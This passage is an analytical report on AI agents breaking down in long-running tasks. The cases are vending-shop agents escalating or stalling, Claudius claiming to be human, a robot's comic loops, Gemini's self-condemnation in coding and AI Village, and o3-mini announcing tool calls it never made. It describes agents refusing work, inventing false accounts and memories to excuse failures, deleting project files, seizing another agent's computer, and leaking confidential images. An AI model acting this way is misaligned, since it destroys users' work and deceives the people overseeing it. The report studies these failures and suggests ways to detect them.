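Anthropic and Andon Labs run a similar shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius as the shopkeeper. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the shop's second phase, describes how the company gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. The two agents discussed strategy in their own Slack channel. Both ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.

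Staff sometimes came in to find the agents had been talking all night. In one published exchange, Cash writes "eternal transcendence infinite complete" and reports that the business has grown from $0 to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes and has an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius repeats the phrase, calls it the pinnacle of achievement, and adds an "ultimate final confirmation" with a list of metrics, including the 27 notes documenting the journey.

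The exchange closely resembles Haiku's later messages, with capital letters, stacked superlatives and exact figures in the middle of nonsense, but its tone is triumphant rather than outraged. No failure set it off, so it isn't a breakdown in the sense defined earlier. This style of writing can therefore appear without a crisis, and finding it in a failing run doesn't show that the failure caused it.

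Each agent's message is the other's next input, so if one repeats a phrase and makes it slightly grander, the other starts from the grander version. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson hypothesized that after a few hours the context fills up with the agents' own talk instead of outside information. He thought they then drift back to their training and act as helpful assistants who agree with each other. Andon Labs had also grouped the agents' messages by meaning, and a language model labeled one group "religious, existential."

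Anthropic says more aggressive prompting eventually solved the problem, apparently on its own and without a new model. The shop kept trading in the meantime. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

The overnight talk and the "nuclear" crisis may come from the same shop. Both accounts involve a chief-executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 and contain the word "empire" and the name "Vendings and Stuff". Andon Labs anonymized its examples, so it is unclear whether the shop is the same, and it is safer not to count them as two separate cases.

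### The shopkeeper that claimed to wear a blazer

Claudius had a stranger episode in the shop's first phase, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. Anthropic's *Project Vend* dates it to 31 March and 1 April 2025.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became irritated and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the family in *The Simpsons*.

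The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. (Its email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.)

When Claudius noticed that the date was April 1, it used April Fool's Day to explain why it had claimed to be human. Its notes describe a meeting with security at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. The meeting never took place, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave employees the same explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

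Claudius recovered by inventing a second false story that explained away the first, not by checking a fact, as the simulated agents could have done. Claudius could then resume normal work, so a return to useful behaviour is weak evidence that an agent has understood what went wrong.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius got out of it. The company notes that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was talking to people over Slack when its instructions specified email. Those instructions also described it as the machine's owner and gave it a name and a home office, although they stated that it was a digital agent. These details might have made it easier for Claudius to take on a human role, but they were present all month and the episode lasted about a day.

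Claudius's threat to change suppliers and its later emails to security resemble the simulated runs, but the threat was mild and directed at a real business partner, and the emails were about Claudius's own confusion, not someone else's crime. Human contact also played a different role. The employees answered promptly and truthfully, and their answers seem to have pushed Claudius further into its story before it found a way to drop it.

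### The robot that could not charge

The last episode involves a robot rather than a business. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can direct a small wheeled robot around an office. The model chooses actions such as driving, turning, taking a photo or returning to the charging dock, and the robot carries them out. During early development, before the actual tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was controlling the robot when its battery ran low while the dock was malfunctioning.

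The program kept sending the same instruction to redock. The model's first answer was an orderly report that docking had timed out, the battery was at 19% and not charging, and a person might have to move the robot closer. After the second failure, it sensibly recommended that somebody check for obstacles and make sure the dock had power, but nobody acted on this advice.

The published excerpt resumes at what the model called loop 21, a mock computer crash in which the system "has achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". Loop 22 is an existential crisis that includes the question of whether a battery percentage exists when nobody observes it. In loop 23 the robot is in therapy for "docking anxiety". Loop 24 is a play whose characters include the battery and the voltage, and loop 25 is a musical with invented reviews.

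The model copied the same readings (19%, 14.11 volts and −0.91 amperes) accurately into each new format, much as Haiku kept its fee calculation correct. Each loop also ends with a call for technical support, although the request changes from an exorcism to a robot therapist and then to a theatre critic or a system administrator. Despite the jokes, these are still requests for human help, like the one in the model's second answer.

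The repeated instruction works much like the Vending-Bench reminder, yet the vending agent responded with a criminal case and the robot with comedy, though both ran on the same model. The difference may come from what was already in the context. The vending agent had written about unauthorized charges and closure notices, while the robot had only a list of failed attempts and three unchanging numbers.

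Sharrock and colleagues tried to reproduce the behaviour in newer models and could not. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but produced nothing like the long monologues. Sharrock and colleagues don't say how many times they tried, so their result shows that the behaviour had become harder to produce, but not how rare it now is.

They also used a low battery and an apparently broken charger to put pressure on other models, this time offering a repair in return for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, possibly without understanding that the contents were confidential. OpenAI's GPT-5 withheld pictures but revealed the laptop's location. The researchers were concerned with leaks here, and they report no dramatic language from either model.

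### What recurs and what does not

The table compares the episodes by signs readers can check in the published text or the researchers' descriptions. "Official forms" covers notices, case files, permits, status reports and similar formats, including parodies of them.

| Episode | Official forms | Capital letters | Rising stakes | Outside target | Refusal | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, FBI run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody named; report to the FBI | Yes | No clear sign |
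| Haiku 3.5, legal threats | Yes | Yes | Yes | A supplier | No | No |
| Sonnet 3.5, permits | Yes | Not reported | No | None | No | No |
| Sonnet 4, chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No | No |
| Claudius and Seymour Cash | Yes | Yes | Yes, as triumph | None | No | No |
| Sonnet 3.7, identity episode | Slight | Not reported | Yes | A business partner | No | No clear sign |
| Sonnet 3.5, robot | Yes, as parody | Yes | In the language only | None | No | Yes |
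| Sonnet 4, robot | Not reported | Yes | Slight | None | No | Not reported |

The episodes most consistently share official formats and capital letters, and the stakes rise in most of them. But only Haiku accused a named person of wrongdoing and demanded money, and only the FBI run contains an outright refusal to work. Humour is clear only in the robot's text, with puns such as "Post-Traumatic Stack Disorder". The legal-style notices may amuse a reader, but nothing in them shows the model was joking. "Legal threats" describes one Haiku run well, fits the FBI run loosely, and fits the others badly or not at all.

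In nearly all of the dramatic texts, the agents keep announcing an end that doesn't come. Sonnet sent a "final notice" at message 245 and a "final response" at 391, and Haiku sent a "final" one-second notice. The chief executive issued a "final status", Claudius an "ultimate final confirmation", and the robot its "last words". Each time, the program gave the agent another turn. An agent that must write again after saying "final" can repeat itself, escalate or fall silent, and the FBI run shows all three.

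The similarities may come partly from the software as well as from Claude. Axel Backlund said in the Latent Space interview that the first version of Project Vend used almost exactly the same code as Vending-Bench, with the simulated parts swapped out. The robot's program extended the same work. All of these agents ran in loops from one developer that kept prompting them for more text when they had nothing useful left to do.

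Andon Labs also attributes grand language to "many models", although both of its published examples come from Claude Sonnet 4. Without comparable text from other makers' models, capital letters and talk of empires are not enough to distinguish Claude from them. Formal accusations would be more distinctive, but among these episodes they appear only in the two simulated runs with Claude 3.5 models.

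## Despair and giving up in Gemini runs

The claim that Gemini "falls into despair" rests on two runs, one by Gemini 1.5 Pro and one by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both agents tried to restock before their goods had arrived. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, while Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually began selling again. In the excerpts that Backlund and Petersson print, the Gemini agents don't accuse or threaten anyone.

### The money Gemini 1.5 Pro still had

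The Gemini 1.5 Pro excerpt is message 1,729 of 2,000. The agent wrote that it was down to its "last few dollars", that the business was on the verge of collapse, and that it was "hoping for a miracle". But it still had roughly $250 in its account, about half of its starting balance.

That was enough to pay the daily fee for 125 days, or to place two orders the size of the $117 Red Bull order from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run. The agent probably also had roughly $190 in unsold goods or uncollected cash at that point, unless it made a large profit in its last 271 messages. No Gemini 1.5 Pro run finished with a net worth below $439.20. Net worth includes unsold goods and money in the machine as well as cash.

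Gemini 1.5 Pro's inaction followed fairly reasonably from its false belief that it had only $3. An agent with that balance can't afford an order and will soon miss its fee, so it can do little but wait and hope. With $250 and some stock, the sensible next step was to fill the machine and order more. The false belief also removed the main reason to check the balance, because an agent that thinks it can't buy anything has little use for the exact figure.

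Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false belief that somebody was stealing from it gave it a reason to write more emails, whereas an agent that thinks its money is gone has a reason to stop. The content of the false belief may explain some of the difference between escalation and despair, whichever model holds it.

One message is weak evidence that the agent gave up, especially since the agent also claims in it to be tracking its inventory by hand and concentrating on large items. Backlund and Petersson base that interpretation on the full trace. Their averages also support it, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's tool use dropped noticeably over its runs, and it and GPT-4o used email the least of the four main models.

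### How Gemini 2.0 Flash started selling again

At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to the automatic reminder by writing that its business had failed and that it could no longer continue the mission. It then stopped giving useful responses. The next published excerpt comes more than 700 messages later, at message 970. By then the agent was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. (It had a web search tool and needed no permission to use it.)

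The harness sent the same reminder again. At message 972, the agent asked whether it was just a collection of algorithms, "doomed to endlessly repeat the same tasks". The quoted phrase fairly describes the agent's situation, since it kept receiving an identical line of text.

By message 1,002, the model was writing in brackets and in the third person. It described "the agent" staring into the digital void and barely noticing a new email, which the agent assumed was another notice about products it couldn't get. Then a "tiny spark of curiosity" made the agent check the inbox. At message 1,081, the model wrote that the agent had seen this email before but had now noticed its date, which was after the agent's attempt to stock the machine. The agent asked its sub-agent to restock again, which worked, and it made some sales.

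The agent must have called the email tool at some point, since it later reasoned correctly about the date of a delivery email, and the restocking needed a tool call too. So for a while, the agent was doing real work while also telling the story.

### Why Flash recovered and Sonnet did not

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's FBI run began with the same mistake, and the model also announced the end at message 245. The two runs then diverged.

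| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FBI run | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Message 245 | Sends a final notice of closure | Declares that the business has failed |
| Later view of the business | It does not exist and belongs to the FBI | It has failed |
| Response to the reminder | Refuses, and lists tool use as a possible crime | Begs for a task |
| Simulated clock | Apparently stopped after message 471 | Moved far enough for the goods to arrive |
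| Outcome | Empty reply at message 1,076, where the run ends | Restocks after message 1,081 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash could read an email without contradicting what it had already written, because a failed business can still receive one. Sonnet had written that its business could not exist, so reading an email would have contradicted its story.

Flash must also have made at least one tool call after its failed restocking, or the goods would never have arrived. In Sonnet's run, simulated time apparently never advanced again.

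The story format may also have helped Gemini get back to work, because a story needs a next event and an unread email was one of the few available. This is a guess from one run, and an odd format does not always have this effect, as Sonnet's mock crime database shows.

Whether a run looks like a permanent collapse also depends on chance and on how long the run lasts. Sonnet's run ended at message 1,076, and Flash noticed the date at message 1,081. If Flash's run had ended when Sonnet's did, it would look like another permanent collapse. The repeated reminder prompted much of Flash's strange text, but it also gave Flash hundreds of extra chances to recover. If the "submit" tool had worked, Flash would probably have quit at message 245.

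Backlund and Petersson mention no pleas or existential questions from the four Gemini 1.5 Flash runs that failed within days, or from Gemini 2.0 Pro, which also stopped selling early. They may have left out gloomy text from these runs, but the published evidence for "despair" comes from two runs out of at least 16.

### Self-condemning loops in coding tools

In 2025, Gemini produced much harsher text about itself in programming sessions. Users reported this on X and Reddit, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI failures, dates their reports between June and early August.

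A screenshot from X user Duncan Haldane shows Gemini quitting. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) quotes the model calling the code and the test "cursed" and itself "a fool", recommending a more competent assistant, and announcing that it would delete the project. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. This fits the definition of despair, and it did more damage than the vending runs because the agent destroyed its own work, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro left its money and stock untouched.

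The best-documented case comes from a Reddit user who left Gemini to debug a compiler unattended in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log. After its first attempt, the model expressed hope that a major rewrite had solved the problem. Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error. After four more attempts, it wrote that the moment of truth had come, then wrote "I am defeated" and resumed debugging.

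The model made more than 20 further attempts, and its comments became more despairing. It called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man" with no more ideas. In its final report, it wrote that the bug was in its own brain and apologized for the trouble. It then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and an ever wider set of universes, and finally repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

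For most of the session, the agent's language was a poor guide to its behavior, because it made more than 20 further attempts after declaring defeat. Only the final report meets both parts of the definition. We can't tell from the log whether gloom made the debugging worse, since a hard bug could cause both the failed attempts and the comments about them. The 86 repetitions were useless to the person who came back to read the log.

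On August 7, 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behavior an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". His post did not explain what caused the loop, and PC Gamer noted that he had not followed up. Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said it had made updates while it worked on a permanent solution.

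### "Panic" in a Pokémon game

A month earlier, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) had described a different kind of dramatic text under the heading "Agent Panic". In a project streamed on Twitch, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the role-playing game *Pokémon Blue*. When the player's Pokémon were low on health or power points (which limit how often they can use their moves), the model's reasoning repeatedly returned to the need to heal the team or escape from the dungeon at once.

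During these stretches the model's reasoning seemed to get worse. In particular, it stopped using its pathfinder, a separate copy of Gemini with instructions for planning a route across the map, even when it was trying to leave. The pathfinder could solve one of the game's difficult mazes in a single attempt. Twitch viewers had seen the pattern often enough to point it out as it happened.

The report describes this as a correlation that observers could see, and gives no measurements. Low health is also more likely in hard parts of the game, where any player makes more mistakes. The agent kept acting, so its "panic" was not despair. It was also right that its resources were low, unlike Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrongly believed it was short of money.

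The same report describes a closer parallel to the vending runs, which it calls "context poisoning". The Pokémon harness stores the agent's goals and regular summaries of its progress. Once a false claim gets into several of these, the agent can pursue an impossible goal for a long time. In some cases, it deliberately let its whole team faint so that the game would move it to a healing center, which costs half the player's money. The agent was following a plan rather than giving up, but it lost money to escape a problem it could have solved by leaving.

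Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini reviewed the game and tried to point out errors. *Beyond Memory* recommends a separate check on beliefs for much the same reason. But Google's report lists this reviewer among the causes of the agent's fixations. A reviewer given the same contaminated text can apparently repeat a false belief instead of correcting it.

Repeated failure alone did not always make Gemini 2.5 Pro panic or give up. On one road in the game, a timing problem in the harness trapped it on a single tile. It tried one approach after another for four hours, then escaped with a flying move that players normally use for travel.

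### A plea for help and an imagined enemy

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies use their own computers, share a group chat and work towards common goals. In summer 2025, the agents ran competing T-shirt shops. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided that its computer was failing and published an online plea titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes Gemini's claim that it was stuck because of a "fundamentally broken environment" and "not due to a lack of strategy or effort".

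In notes added to *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an account of the contest in the agent's voice, human editors write that most of the supposed bugs were Gemini's own mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place, although its terminal did have a real fault at one point. Gemini had also emailed the help desk before publishing the plea, and then ignored the reply. As in the vending runs, the agent already had what it needed but did not look at it. Meanwhile, a competing Claude agent was making sales.

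A year later, the same model was still in the Village and was blaming a "hostile adversary" for sabotaging its computer. In June 2026, the organizers asked the other agents to help it. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that may contain errors, reports that evidence did not change Gemini's mind at first. When a web search worked, Gemini took this as proof that it had outwitted the adversary's filter.

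The others persuaded Gemini to run two simple tests, a download command and a simulated software installation. Both succeeded, and Gemini withdrew its claim. The whole process took nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory, but its work had not improved. It accepted goals again but now blamed bugs for its failures, though it was mostly still misclicking.

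In both Gemini recoveries, the agent changed its mind after observing something it could not easily reconcile with its belief. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this was the date of an email. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already explained away a working search, and it changed its mind only after a test that other agents had proposed specifically to check its belief. In its FBI run, Sonnet had nobody to propose such a test.

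### Gemini 3 and later models

Published accounts of Gemini 3 Pro describe suspicion more than self-condemnation. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, is based on many hours of watching AI Village. They are not affiliated with the project and say their account is far from rigorous. They describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as switching between a sense of superiority and "theatrical self-flagellation", and Gemini 3 Pro as treating its surroundings as a battlefield. For example, managing its inbox became a "war of attrition".

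After a staff member told the agents that they were misreading their own mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro also asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs it had reported, but the volunteer could not. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and did not mention the staff member. Claudius had similarly ended its identity episode with a false account that let it move on.

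*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, reports that the model often assumes it is being tested and that everything around it is fake. An agent that believes this might also stop working, but not because it thinks it has failed.

These accounts are informal and mostly come from one project, so they don't show that self-condemning loops ended with Gemini 2.5. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model rewrites the Gemini reasoning shown to viewers, which would make its tone unreliable. However, Gemini 3 Pro's high average net worth in the *EcoGym* vending task suggests that it wasn't giving up early in most runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the agents that tried to help Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2026, though Gemini 3.1 Pro began by taking over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking.

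### A looping fault or a habit of self-blame

Kilpatrick attributes the coding episodes to a repetition fault. A language model generates each new piece of text based on what came before, and a phrase that has already appeared several times can become more likely to appear again. On this reading, the model repeats insults because they were already in the log, not because of its opinion of itself, and in another session it might have repeated lines of code instead.

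Alternatively, training may have left Gemini disposed to blame itself when it fails. The loop would then be only the last stage of that response, and fixing the repetition would leave the self-blame in place.

The order of events in the Cursor log suggests a disposition toward self-criticism rather than just a looping fault. Gemini called itself a fool after about three attempts, and its comments grew darker over more than 20 others before it began repeating one sentence. The text in Haldane's screenshot has no verbatim loop. In controlled tests, *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) also found self-deprecating spirals in Gemini 2.5 Flash without a collapse into incoherence. A looping fault explains the 86 repetitions well, but not why Gemini began insulting itself.

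In one AI Village episode, however, the repetition came before the gloomy text. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept posting the same chat message and couldn't stop. It then wrote that a "compulsion" was turning its attempts at self-correction into the failure itself. Looping and a tendency to despair could reinforce each other in this way.

Researchers could separate these two explanations by restarting a session like the one in Cursor many times from a point before the first insult, while preventing the model from repeating any phrase exactly. The insults should largely disappear if they come only from looping, but the model should keep producing new ones if it has a disposition to blame itself. Researchers could also force a loop of neutral text in a task that is going well, to see whether repetition alone makes the model's output gloomy.

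Even if the disposition is real, "self-blame" may be too narrow a name for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro blamed nobody for its imagined poverty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its computer in 2025 and an enemy in 2026. In the coding sessions, the model had written much of the failing code itself, so it had little else to blame. Gemini models may tend to treat setbacks as catastrophes, and the setting may determine who or what they blame.

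## Waiting and malformed tool calls in OpenAI model runs

OpenAI's models broke down more quietly than Claude or Gemini in the first Vending-Bench runs. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent kept saying it was moving to the next day but never called the tool to do so. In other runs the tools worked, but for long periods the agent used them only to wait. These two kinds of stalling affect the business differently and look different in the trace.

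### About 1,300 messages without a tool call

The run began with the usual mistake about a delivery, and o3-mini tried to contact someone who could resolve the problem. Backlund and Petersson do not quote these requests, so it is unclear whether they grew harsher, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did.

Later, the agent stopped making valid tool calls. The published excerpt starts at message 757 with the automatic reminder to continue by using tools. o3-mini replied that it would advance the simulation and named the correct tool, `wait_for_next_day`. But it only wrote a sentence and didn't call the tool, so nothing happened and the harness sent the reminder again. The agent then wrote "Advancing the simulation to the next day", again naming the tool. After another reminder, it repeated that reply word for word.

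Backlund and Petersson describe this as typing out tool calls instead of using the correct format. But the three printed replies only announce a call, without attempting the format.

The agent made no valid call in about the last 1,300 messages of the run, which ended at its limit of 2,000. Its last successful call must therefore have come near message 700, before the excerpt begins. About half of the messages after that were reminders, so around 650 were replies from o3-mini.

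Only tool calls advance simulated time, so the clock did not move during the stall and the business was charged no fees, even though the stall took up almost two thirds of the run. The final net worth was $369.05, which was $130.95 below the starting balance. The agent had lost that money, about the price of 65 daily fees, before the stall began.

### How the agent's own replies became a pattern

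o3-mini's context window was filling with exchanges in which a reminder led to an announcement and no tool call. A reminder and a reply of this length take up roughly 35 tokens. If the later replies were similar, 650 such pairs would fill about 23,000 of the 30,000 tokens that the model could see. Most examples of correct tool calls would have dropped out by then.

Repetition may have made further repetition more likely here, as it may have in Gemini's coding loops. Researchers call this effect self-reinforcement and measure it as the average probability that a model gives to each token of a sentence after N earlier copies:

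TP_N = (1/L) Σ P(w_i | N copies of the sentence, w_1 … w_(i−1))

Here L is the number of tokens in the sentence and w_i is its i-th token. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that this value rises almost steadily with N. In one example, the researchers repeated the sentence "Answer is A", and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

The effect is usually stronger for sentences to which the model already assigns a high probability, according to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). A model's own replies tend to be such sentences, so they are prone to looping. The effect also occurs in speech models. For *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into the context of models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models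 repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

Evidence from agents is closer to the vending case. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, or how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Each part of a new reply drew heavily on the corresponding part of earlier replies, as if the model were following a template. As the context grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. The Vending-Bench reminder arrives as a user message, so it might have done little to interrupt a long series of identical replies.

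Wan and colleagues compared a sliding window, similar to the one in Vending-Bench, with a method that deletes all but the latest exchange whenever twelve have built up. GPT-4o mini's average score across eight tasks rose from 66.0 with the sliding window to 71.1 with periodic deletion. Nobody has published the same test on o3-mini's vending trace, so self-reinforcement is a likely but undemonstrated explanation for the loop. Self-reinforcement also doesn't explain why the agent left out the first tool call.

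### Why the reminder met refusal in one run and repetition in another

The reminder was consistent with o3-mini's claim that it was advancing the simulation, and the agent could agree with it indefinitely without doing anything. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's FBI run, the same reminder contradicted the agent's claim that the business had closed, and the agent refused to continue.

In both runs the agent continued its own earlier text. Sonnet kept inventing new formats for the same claim of closure, whereas o3-mini reused one sentence. The visible text may not show the whole difference, though. o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem internally before it replies. The published excerpt doesn't include that reasoning, so we can't tell whether it was as flat as the replies.

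The reminder also didn't tell o3-mini what was wrong. Telling an agent to use its tools does little to correct the mistake if the agent is acting as though it has just used one. The harness for *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a test of long-lived assistants, gives a more specific instruction for a similar fault. If an agent writes plain text without a tool call, the harness prompts it to resend the text through a named tool.

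Another option is to treat the lack of a valid command as a decision to wait. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of six coffee businesses, an agent that gives no valid command within 30 minutes of real time automatically waits for the next day. Under that rule, o3-mini's output would have looked like waiting instead of a technical fault. Its announcement would eventually have taken effect, and the agent would have paid its fee and received any new email as time moved on.

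### Waiting with tools that work

o3-mini also had idle periods in which its tools worked normally. Even in its most profitable run, there were times when it only skipped from day to day, without restocking or emailing suppliers. Backlund and Petersson single out o3-mini for long periods of very low tool use, which coincided with a drop in net worth at around day 150.

An agent with a full machine can do nothing for several days and still make money. Waiting becomes a mistake when the machine runs empty and the agent neither restocks it nor orders more.

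| | Announcing a call without making it | Waiting with working tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clock | Stops | Keeps moving |
| Daily fee | No further charges | $2 a day |
| Goods in transit | Never arrive | Arrive as usual |
| Automatic reminder | After every reply | None |
| What ends the run | The message limit | The message limit or ten days of unpaid fees |

An agent could therefore wait beside an empty machine until its money ran out and never see a reminder.

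The decline around day 150 is based on few runs. A run of 2,000 messages can reach day 150 only if the agent uses about 13 messages a day or fewer. Busier agents have already reached the limit, so the later averages come from the quieter runs. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the general fall in tool use to this shrinking number of runs. The drop in net worth is better evidence of a real problem, since it means the remaining agents no longer earned enough to cover a $2 fee.

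The paper doesn't report what came before these idle periods. A breakdown, as defined earlier, starts with a perceived failure, but o3-mini might have neglected a business it believed was running well. The idle periods resemble stalling, but only the worst run shows the full sequence from mistake to inactivity.

GPT-4o fits the same pattern less clearly. Its tool use fell noticeably over time, and it was among the models that used email least, although email is the only way to order goods. It made sales in every run, so it always stocked the machine at least once. On average, its sales stopped on day 65, halfway through the run. That suggests about 64 more days without a sale, with fees of $128, most of the model's average loss of $165. Backlund and Petersson print no GPT-4o trace, so these figures can't show whether the agent was waiting, confused or trying something that didn't work.

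Low output doesn't always mean inactivity, as an example from a different setting shows. GPT-4o achieved little during its 12 days in AI Village in April 2025. AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors, quotes another agent's comment that it "tends to pause or 'hang' during long tasks". But GPT-4o also performed about 109 computer actions an hour. It repeatedly opened a drawing program when trying to check its email, and over several sessions it got stuck on the same screen for creating a PIN.

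### What the starting balance and the daily fee changed

If financial pressure causes agents to stall, an agent with more money or no fee should do better. This can be checked in runs where Backlund and Petersson varied GPT-4o mini's balance and fee. They changed one setting at a time and ran each version five times. They compared units sold rather than net worth, because changing the balance or fee directly changes net worth.

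| Starting balance | Daily fee | Days until fees alone use up the balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2 | 250 | 473 units on average in the standard runs |
| $100 | $2 | 50 | Far fewer units |
| $2,500 | $2 | 1,250 | Slightly more units, with wide variation |
| $500 | $0 | Never | No increase in units |
| $500 | $5 | 100 | Every run ended before day 100 |

Net worth rose in two of the five standard runs, while the other three failed early without significant sales. GPT-4o mini's prices were also too low to earn much.

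With $100, the agent has less time to find a supplier before its money runs out and can't afford a large first order, so stress isn't needed to explain the result. The $5 fee also shortens the time available, whatever the agent does.

In the zero-fee runs, the agent had ample opportunity to recover from a mistake, yet it got stuck waiting. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to the lack of a recurring fee to push it to act. Their explanation is reasonable, but the sales figures don't show that the agent was more passive than it was with a $2 fee.

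Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, found a similar pattern with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment placed 16 agents in a simulated world where each had to consume a fixed amount of food every turn or die. When they needed 2 units per turn, the agents mostly moved around and gathered resources, completing 11 trades in one run and 12 in another. They completed 29 trades when they needed 5 units and only 8 when they needed 7. Pasichnyk interprets this as evidence that agents cooperate best under moderate pressure.

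The drop at the highest cost occurred largely because the agents died, ending the game after 20 turns instead of 60. They made 0.4 trades per turn, close to the 0.48 at the supposed optimum and twice the rate at the lowest cost. Almost every setting had only one run, so the exact peak means little. Still, the experiment fits the vending results, in that high costs cut a run short and low costs give an agent little reason to change what it is doing. Neither effect explains why o3-mini stopped making tool calls.

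### Why stalling is easy to miss

Stalling is harder to find in a trace than escalation because it lacks searchable signs such as threats, capital letters or the name of a government agency. A single announcement like o3-mini's looks like normal progress, and every profitable run includes calls to wait for the next day. People are also less likely to share a log of 650 polite sentences than an email to the FBI. Published examples therefore probably make stalling look rarer than it is. Stalling can be just as damaging as escalation, as when GPT-5-mini agents in one simulated town died because they failed to act.

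Some standard results also don't show that a run has stalled. Net worth barely changes if the simulated clock stops. The proportion of a run before sales end is measured in simulated days, so a run can spend 1,300 messages on a single day without lowering it.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measures inactivity directly. Its agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days and get a chance to act every 12 hours, or 60 times in 30 days. For every 30-day period, the researchers calculate the share of those chances in which the agent made at least one tool call, and they report the lowest share. This shows a month of low activity that an average over the whole year could hide.

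By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the most active of the eight models, scoring 99.4% with a simple harness and 66.1% with a more elaborate one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.0% and 31.7%. Kimi K2.6 scored only 10.6% and 17.8%, so it used roughly six to eleven of its 60 chances in its least active month. The inactivity seen in o3-mini, whatever its cause, is clearly not general among OpenAI's 2026 models.

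Low activity alone doesn't prove a breakdown either. Qwen3.7-Max scored just 22.2% with the elaborate harness and still finished with more assets than any other model. Suppliers in *MerchantBench* ship goods directly to customers, so a shop can keep selling while its manager does nothing. A vending machine eventually runs empty. To find stalling there, a monitor would have to combine several signs:

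- **Replies without a tool call.** Several in a row suggest that the agent is announcing actions without carrying them out. This count should use messages, because the simulated date may not change.
- **Tool calls per simulated day.** The count should leave out calls that only skip to the next day, or an agent that does nothing but wait will look active.
- **Days without a sale.** These matter most when the machine is empty and no order is on its way.

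A program could also compare what an agent announces with what it does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a 2026 study of coding agents, sorts plans and tool calls into the same six types of action, such as reading files or running commands, so that a program can match them. The study counts an ordinary reply as a plan only if it comes before the last tool call of the session. This rule would need to change to catch o3-mini's 650 replies, which all came after its last call.

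### Whether a formatting fault is a behavior

One could object that o3-mini's worst run doesn't show how the model responds to failure. The agent chose an available action and named the right tool, and its only error was the format of the call. A harness that accepted looser formatting could have recognized the tool's name and carried out the call. On this view, the run should be classed as a software fault and not compared to Sonnet's legal threats.

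OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* partly supports the objection. It warns that o3, a later model, may promise to call a tool without doing so, and classes this as a hallucination. It presents o3 and o4-mini as significantly better than o3-mini at calling tools, which suggests that the older model was simply worse at it.

However, the guide's remedies go beyond fixing the format. OpenAI recommends explicitly telling the model not to promise a tool call for later. The guide also describes rare "lazy behavior" in o3, such as claiming to lack time or promising to follow up separately, and advises developers to remove old tool results from long conversations. Because the tendency depends on instructions and conversation history, it is a behavior in the ordinary sense, even if its cause is technical.

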